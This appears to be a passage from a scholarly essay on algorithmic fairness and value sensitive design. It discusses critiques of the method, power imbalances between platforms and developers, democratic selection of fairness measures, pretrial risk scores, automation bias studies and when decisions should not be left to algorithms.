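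Jacobs and Huldtgren let designers choose their own ethical theory, and they acknowledge the criticism that people specify and weigh the same principles differently. Two teams could therefore choose different theories and build different systems, each with a respectable justification, so the disagreement would remain. But outsiders could see each team's reasoning and challenge it.

The method's founders have deliberately avoided committing it to one theory. In their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry explain that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) do not reply to Jacobs and Huldtgren directly, but in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework* they call the method *formative*, meaning that it guides designers within certain bounds and leaves the exact steps to them. They compare it to a compass. The method still includes some firm commitments,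 for instance that designers must address the interests of indirect stakeholders.

Designers are also free to add an ethical theory. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022) describes how van Wynsberghe did this for healthcare robots, using care ethics to organise the relevant values under attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. The founders allow such a theory and Jacobs and Huldtgren want to require one, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

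They still disagree about what to do when values conflict and nobody has chosen a theory. Friedman and Hendry suggest that stakeholders either concentrate on actions they can all support or pause until they reach a consensus. This may work for an office screen that nobody urgently needs, but it is less helpful in the COMPAS dispute, because courts have to keep sentencing people while the argument continues. Friedman and colleagues themselves list how to prioritise values among the method's unsolved problems. In *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, Yetim (2011) proposes that participants deliberate about their values, norms and goals, which is related to Wong's proposal for democratic choice.

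The objection is awkward for Simon and colleagues because they agree with Binns that most fairness measures have too little philosophical grounding, yet the method they recommend does not supply that grounding by itself. With it, designers examine several ideas of fairness but get no guidance on how to choose between them. Simon and colleagues mention criticism of the method only in a footnote, where they note that there has been a good deal of it and refer to two other works. This is a weakness in a review for newcomers, who could easily conclude that the method resolves the disputes over fairness.

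### When designers lack the power to decide

Even a team that agrees on its values may be unable to act on them. Judith Simon later co-wrote a paper on this problem, with Mattis Jacobs of Universität Hamburg (not Naomi Jacobs) as first author. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Mattis Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) defines power as the ability to bring about a design decision even against resistance. It considers technologies that depend on other people's technologies, as an iPhone app depends on Apple's operating system.

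Some iPhone apps got around Apple's restrictions on location data by reading the hardware addresses of devices connected to the phone and looking them up in public databases of device locations. In 2017 Apple blocked access to the addresses, which protected users' privacy but also disabled apps that had used them to provide network services. The developers of those apps could not choose a form of privacy protection that would have kept their products working, because Apple had already made the decision.

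From this and other cases, Mattis Jacobs and his co-authors derive four factors that determine how power affects the method:

- **Decentralisation.** Apple can impose a decision on its own. In the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, the core developers needed others to cooperate when they wanted to reverse a theft of about $55 million. Most of the people running the network installed the necessary update, but a minority refused and the network split.
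- **Core or periphery.** Decisions about an operating system affect more people than decisions about one app, so they tend to cause more conflict. App developers have fewer people to negotiate with but must work within limits that others have set.
- **Timing.** Apple can rule out a design in advance through its technical interfaces, or reject a finished app when the developer submits it to the app store.
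- **Phase.** Powerful actors can influence how designers define a value, how much weight they give it, how they put it into code and how they judge the result. No investigation is free from this influence.

The authors conclude that app developers on a highly centralised platform can hardly make meaningful use of value sensitive design. If Apple's own designers used it, they could shape thousands of apps at once. But some tasks are too large for designers, such as dealing with near-monopolies, monitoring shifts in power over many years and preventing platforms from blocking others' attempts to account for values. The authors want regulators to do part of this work. They saw promise in the Digital Markets Act, then a European proposal and now law, and suggested stricter duties for platforms that control how others design their products.

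Their argument rests on a few cases, and the Apple ones concern privacy, so applying it to fairness is an inference. The recruitment study by He and colleagues supports that inference. They point out that employers can pay to promote their vacancies and so influence which jobs a platform recommends. Employers may also keep their criteria vague to retain flexibility or avoid legal liability. Designers can record that applicants want reasons for a rejection, but the employers who would have to give those reasons are often the platform's paying customers. He and colleagues also call for regulation, because job seekers usually have little influence over the design.

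### How designers use the method

In practice, designers often carry out only part of the method. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) found 37 studies that applied it to AI without altering it. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds of investigation. Only one reported repeating any of them. An earlier review by Winkler and Spiekermann, which covered technologies other than AI, found repetition in four of 17 projects. Some researchers may have repeated steps without reporting it. Several of the AI studies also revised prototypes after feedback, which Cociancig and Heuer evidently did not count as repeating an investigation.

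They found other weaknesses that matter for fairness. The studies rarely explain how the researchers identified stakeholders or settled conflicts between values. Most technical investigations translate values into design requirements, but few follow a structured method, so the results depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. Researchers usually took freedom from bias from the literature or their own views, and less often from stakeholders. Only two studies took their values from an explicit ethical theory. Cociancig and Heuer think the only practical effect of doing so is to replace the founders' list of values with another list and an order of priority, but such an order is much of what Jacobs and Huldtgren were asking for.

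There is also little evidence on whether the method leads to better systems. Friedman and colleagues explain that early projects mainly had to prove that designers could account for values at all. They now want a collection of successful and failed projects, and ways to test whether a design supports its intended values. Without such tests, nobody can say how much fairer the method makes an algorithm.

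Machine learning makes the lack of repetition more serious. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) write that people may not understand how a system learned what it does, which makes it harder to check whether the system respects a value. A system that keeps learning may also change in ways that undo the values its designers built into it. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want designers to monitor a system throughout its life and redesign it when necessary. This could help catch emergent bias, but designers would have to keep returning to their investigations for years after launch, and only one of the 37 AI projects reported repeating an investigation at all.

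## Social conditions, political choice and when not to use an algorithm

Simon and colleagues' third complaint about fairness research is that its focus on technology hides the conditions that produce inequality. A team can monitor its system for years after launch and still miss injustice that lies outside it. Simon and colleagues add that algorithmic systems also create social orders of their own. They acknowledge some progress, such as the effort in 2020 to include more work from law, the social sciences and the humanities at the field's main conference.

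### Inequality that begins outside the algorithm

The argument about hidden conditions comes from Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*. They argue that technical adjustments are not enough to prevent discrimination. They draw on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who thinks a society can wrong people by giving them too few resources, disrespecting their group or shutting them out of political decisions. Technology can contribute to these wrongs, but people also discriminate by other means, and may go on doing so after developers have corrected the software.

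Between August 2017 and March 2018, Gangadharan and Niklas interviewed 30 representatives of 28 European civil society organisations. Few of them brought up automated systems. In four pilot interviews, nobody understood or identified with the term "algorithmic discrimination", so the researchers asked about technology, data and discrimination more generally. Groups that work with Roma, migrants, poor people or LGBTQ people talked about police violence, hate speech and access to services. Some described harmful uses of data that involved no sophisticated automation. For example, migrants in Britain avoided healthcare because the National Health Service had agreed to share data with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration. A fairness measure could not have detected this harm, because no prediction was involved.

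These interviews are better evidence of what the organisations considered urgent than of what causes inequality. A group may overlook an algorithm's effects because they are hard to see, and Gangadharan and Niklas note that news coverage of the subject was poor at the time. Their interviewees also described problems that better software could solve. For example, some migrants in Poland could not enrol a child in kindergarten online because the form required a national identity number the child did not have.

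Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, explains how such harm can arise without anyone intending it. Engineers use the best data they can get, hospitals adopt the resulting system and doctors follow its suggestions. Each acts normally, yet an algorithm widely used in American hospitals gave Black patients fewer medical resources. Lin calls this structural injustice because it comes from how many ordinary decisions combine.

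It is less clear what fairness researchers should do about this, since someone who builds hiring software cannot reform the schools. Wong and Simon (2020), in *Thinking about ‘ethics’ in the ethics of AI*, point out that a hiring algorithm may assess only the qualities a job requires and still discriminate, if those qualities are tied to race, gender or class. They want designers to take existing injustice into account and, ideally, reduce it. They also call for binding laws, because companies can satisfy voluntary guidelines with symbolic measures. A modest version of the complaint would be that researchers should compare technical debiasing with other remedies. For example, an employer could do more to reach underrepresented applicants without changing the algorithm. Narayanan notes that researchers have studied the drawbacks and benefits of such steps much less eagerly than the trade-off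 between accuracy and fairness.

### The social orders that algorithms create

The argument about social orders comes from Hoffmann's *Where fairness fails* (2019). She compares fairness research with American antidiscrimination law and thinks both focus too much on finding a single culprit. Courts looked for individuals to blame, and researchers look for bad data or algorithms. Both also tend to consider one characteristic at a time. Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men when they alleged racism and with white women when they alleged sexism. Both fields also concentrate on rights, opportunities and resources, and so neglect harms to dignity, such as the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls".

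Hoffmann also points out that people with more money or time are better able to contest a mistake. Suppose a program wrongly flags 10% of innocent people in both a rich group and a poor one. If the rich get eight in ten of these mistakes overturned and the poor get two in ten, then 2% of innocent rich people and 8% of innocent poor people remain flagged. The institution using the program therefore ends up with unequal false positive rates, even though the program's own rates are equal.

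Her larger claim is that algorithms distribute goods and also help shape the categories and norms by which people judge one another. This is hard to test, and her argument is conceptual and limited to American debates. Narayanan gives a more concrete example. Some employers use software to assess recorded video interviews, mostly to fill jobs in shops and call centres and rarely to hire the engineers who build such software. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of one video, the applicant's score rose considerably. Applicants for low-paid jobs must therefore work out what a machine will score highly, which Narayanan considers demeaning. Fairness measures miss this difference between occupations because they usually compare people within a single system.

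Hoffmann supports Simon and colleagues only in part, because she also criticises Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper, whose account of bias they recommend. She objects that the paper concentrates on disadvantage and recognises bias only where there is an unfair outcome. Simon and colleagues do not mention this objection. They could reply that value sensitive design is broader than the 1996 account, since a design team can treat dignity as a value in its own right.

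### Choosing a fairness measure as a political decision

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Wong argues that choosing a fairness measure is primarily a political decision and only secondarily a technical one. Different measures serve different people. A judge wants a high-risk score to be reliable, while a defendant wants a low chance of being wrongly flagged. A program usually cannot fully satisfy both, so whoever chooses the measure favours some people's interests over others'. A fairer program may also be less accurate, which in a criminal court can mean that more people who are dangerous go free. Wong concludes that the people affected should have a say in the choice.

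He adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for healthcare, where no country can pay for every treatment and people reasonably disagree about priorities. In the preprint of his paper, a choice is legitimate if it meets four conditions:

- Publicity: the decision-makers publish their choice and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language who is likely to gain and who is likely to lose.
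- Relevance: the reasons are ones that "fair-minded" people, who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant. Including many kinds of stakeholders helps to test this.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Regulation: public authorities make sure that the other three conditions are met, including by private companies.

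Critics object that Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded" people, and only compare them to footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a good game. Without a definition, it is unclear which reasons to exclude. Wong therefore considers an amendment by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, who wants decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. In practice, they would choose the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. They could not override a vulnerable person's claim just to make society more efficient.

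The risk program in the earlier example wrongly flagged 20% of law-abiding people in group A and 5% in group B. Under the amendment, a court could no longer defend the program merely by pointing to less crime overall. But a possible victim of crime also has a personal claim, and Wong admits that the amendment does not settle conflicts between personal claims. The amendment also defines reasonable people as those who want decisions that similarly motivated people can accept, which is hardly clearer than "fair-minded".

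Wong also acknowledges that deliberation may exclude people who do not express themselves in formal arguments, and that pressure to agree may suppress real differences. He still prefers it to a simple vote. He discusses an experiment in which researchers asked people online which facts an algorithm could fairly use, then designed the algorithm to match their answers. Wong thinks this is not enough, because the participants never had to give reasons or respond to anyone else's.

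Wielinga and Buijsman say in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024) that Wong and others explain how to democratise AI in more detail than why. Their own answer is that listening to people is part of treating them as equals, even if it does not improve the outcome. They cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that people may have valued being heard or may have discovered that the division was already good.

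Consultation is worth little if decision-makers can ignore it, as Amsterdam did when its Participation Council told the city to stop. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which people are less likely to examine who really holds power because a project is labelled democratic. Wong's conditions on appeal and regulation offer some protection, but they need an authority that can enforce them.

### Equal error rates and unjust detention

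Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts could still use such scores to jail people before trial for crimes they might commit later. Some philosophers and lawyers think this is wrong because it fails to treat people as responsible for their own choices. Narayanan does not take a side, but he thinks the debate over error rates has drawn attention away from this question. He considers it effectively a category error to call an algorithm fair, because justice depends on the whole system that makes the decision.

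He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. They used the answers to calculate how dangerous a defendant would have to be for detention to prevent more harm than it causes. They concluded that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people who should be detained. The choices were hypothetical, and other methods might give a different answer. But if the conclusion is right, equalizing the error rates would only spread unjustified detention more evenly.

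The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows that Narayanan describes the field somewhat too narrowly. It treats complaints that do not depend on comparing groups as part of the fairness literature. Narayanan acknowledges that this work exists, but he claims that comparisons between groups dominate, especially in the audits that companies use to reassure their customers.

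Narayanan also argues that many harms occur because individuals lack protections, such as explanations and appeals, while a system is in use. In the Netherlands, an automated system led to accusations of welfare fraud that people had no opportunity to appeal, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Bias audits and consultations mostly take place during design, but Narayanan is more concerned about what happens afterwards. A person about to lose her benefits because of a wrong record needs someone who can correct it, which a consultation during design does not provide. However, appeals require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

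Narayanan therefore supports the third complaint but gives reasons to doubt the remedy. Simon and colleagues believe that fuller use of value sensitive design would help researchers consider the wider system. Yet a design team cannot abolish pretrial detention, and it may be unable to make a welfare office hire people to hear appeals. Narayanan also draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract, but find out how much they value liberty or safety by choosing between specific policies. If so, a team that tries to settle its values before it has options to compare is likely to go wrong.

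Defenders of the method can answer part of this. The three investigations can happen in any order, so designers can show people several working versions and then revise the list of values. Narayanan himself suggests combining the discussion of goals with building and testing the model. Simon and colleagues also describe empirical investigations that continue once people are using a system, to check whether it fulfils or subverts the intended values. Designers could then discover, for example, that nobody manages to appeal.

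But observing users does not give anyone a right to have a decision overturned. The institution has to grant that right, and designers often lack the power to insist on it. Designers also rarely report repeating their investigations, even before launch. So the reply shows that value sensitive design is compatible with Narayanan's demands, but the protection he wants has to come mainly from law and administration.

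### Human bias and automation bias

In their closing discussion, Simon and colleagues consider cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human thinking. These biases can enter an automated system through its training data. If officials misjudge probabilities or rely on stereotypes, a model trained on their decisions may repeat the errors while appearing neutral.

Automated systems can also correct human errors. Narayanan reports a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' decisions with machine-learning predictions. With the predictions, courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime, while reducing racial disparities. The simulation assumed that courts would follow the predictions. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, however, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially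 mixed urban areas. White defendants therefore benefited more than Black defendants overall, although the two groups gained about equally within each county.

Simon and colleagues end their discussion of cognitive bias with automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output too much and disregard other information. This matters for fairness because institutions often promise that a person will check every automated recommendation. If that person usually accepts the recommendations, the check catches few mistakes.

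Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 trained pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a prediction from an AI system. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The researchers counted a case as automation bias if an expert's first estimate had been correct and the expert then accepted wrong advice. The rate was about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

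The AI still improved the experts' estimates overall. The study was small, covered a single task and did not measure bias against any group of people. The experts also did not repeat the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes. Unlike the experts, a caseworker who checks a fraud flag usually sees the flag before forming her own opinion and may never learn whether she was right.

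The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Designers can influence the interface, and employers can change who is accountable. But encouraging people to overrule the algorithm doesn't always improve decisions. In one study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

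*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that research on human oversight usually focuses on the system's operator. The operator may keep formal authority while the system's output changes what she notices and how confident she feels. The person she is judging, whom value sensitive design would call an indirect stakeholder, may have no influence over any of this.

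### Decisions that algorithms should not make

Simon and colleagues end by asking readers to accept that "not all decision-making processes should be conducted by algorithms". They give no example of such a decision and no test for recognising one. It is also unclear whether they object only to full automation or also to advice from algorithms. This ambiguity matters because automation bias may lead a person who is officially making the decision to follow the algorithm's advice in practice.

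The authors' other papers do not give a test for when to reject an algorithm either. Wong and Simon mention that people can question whether to use autonomous AI in a particular context, but do not say when they should reject it. In his paper on democratic choice, Wong sets aside the question of which uses are permissible and asks how to choose a measure once a use is acceptable. His four conditions could be extended to the question he sets aside if "no algorithm" were among the options, but they would still cover only who chooses and how, not which answer is right.

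Narayanan's chapter suggests two reasons to keep a decision away from algorithms. One is that rules cannot anticipate every case. A Facebook moderator reviewed a photograph of a white family with a Black child. The caption, about homes needing pets, implied that the child was the pet. The moderator recognised the racism at once but could not get the post removed, because the caption and picture were each harmless alone and no rule covered the combination. The people in this case were following rules as mechanically as software would, so the example is really an argument for discretion. Better models would weaken this reason, though Narayanan wrote in 2025 that systems able to adapt policies to new situations and handle appeals were not close.

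The other reason not to use an algorithm is that the decision may be illegitimate, as critics say of jailing people for crimes they have not committed. Greater accuracy would not answer that objection. But the objection applies equally to a judge who predicts crimes without a computer, so it is a reason to stop jailing people for predicted crimes altogether.

Where the practice is legitimate, evaluators would have to compare the algorithm with the people who would otherwise decide, since those people may be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. A useful comparison would cover each method's errors, cost and chance of a successful appeal. It would not settle how much accuracy people should give up to have a human hear their case.
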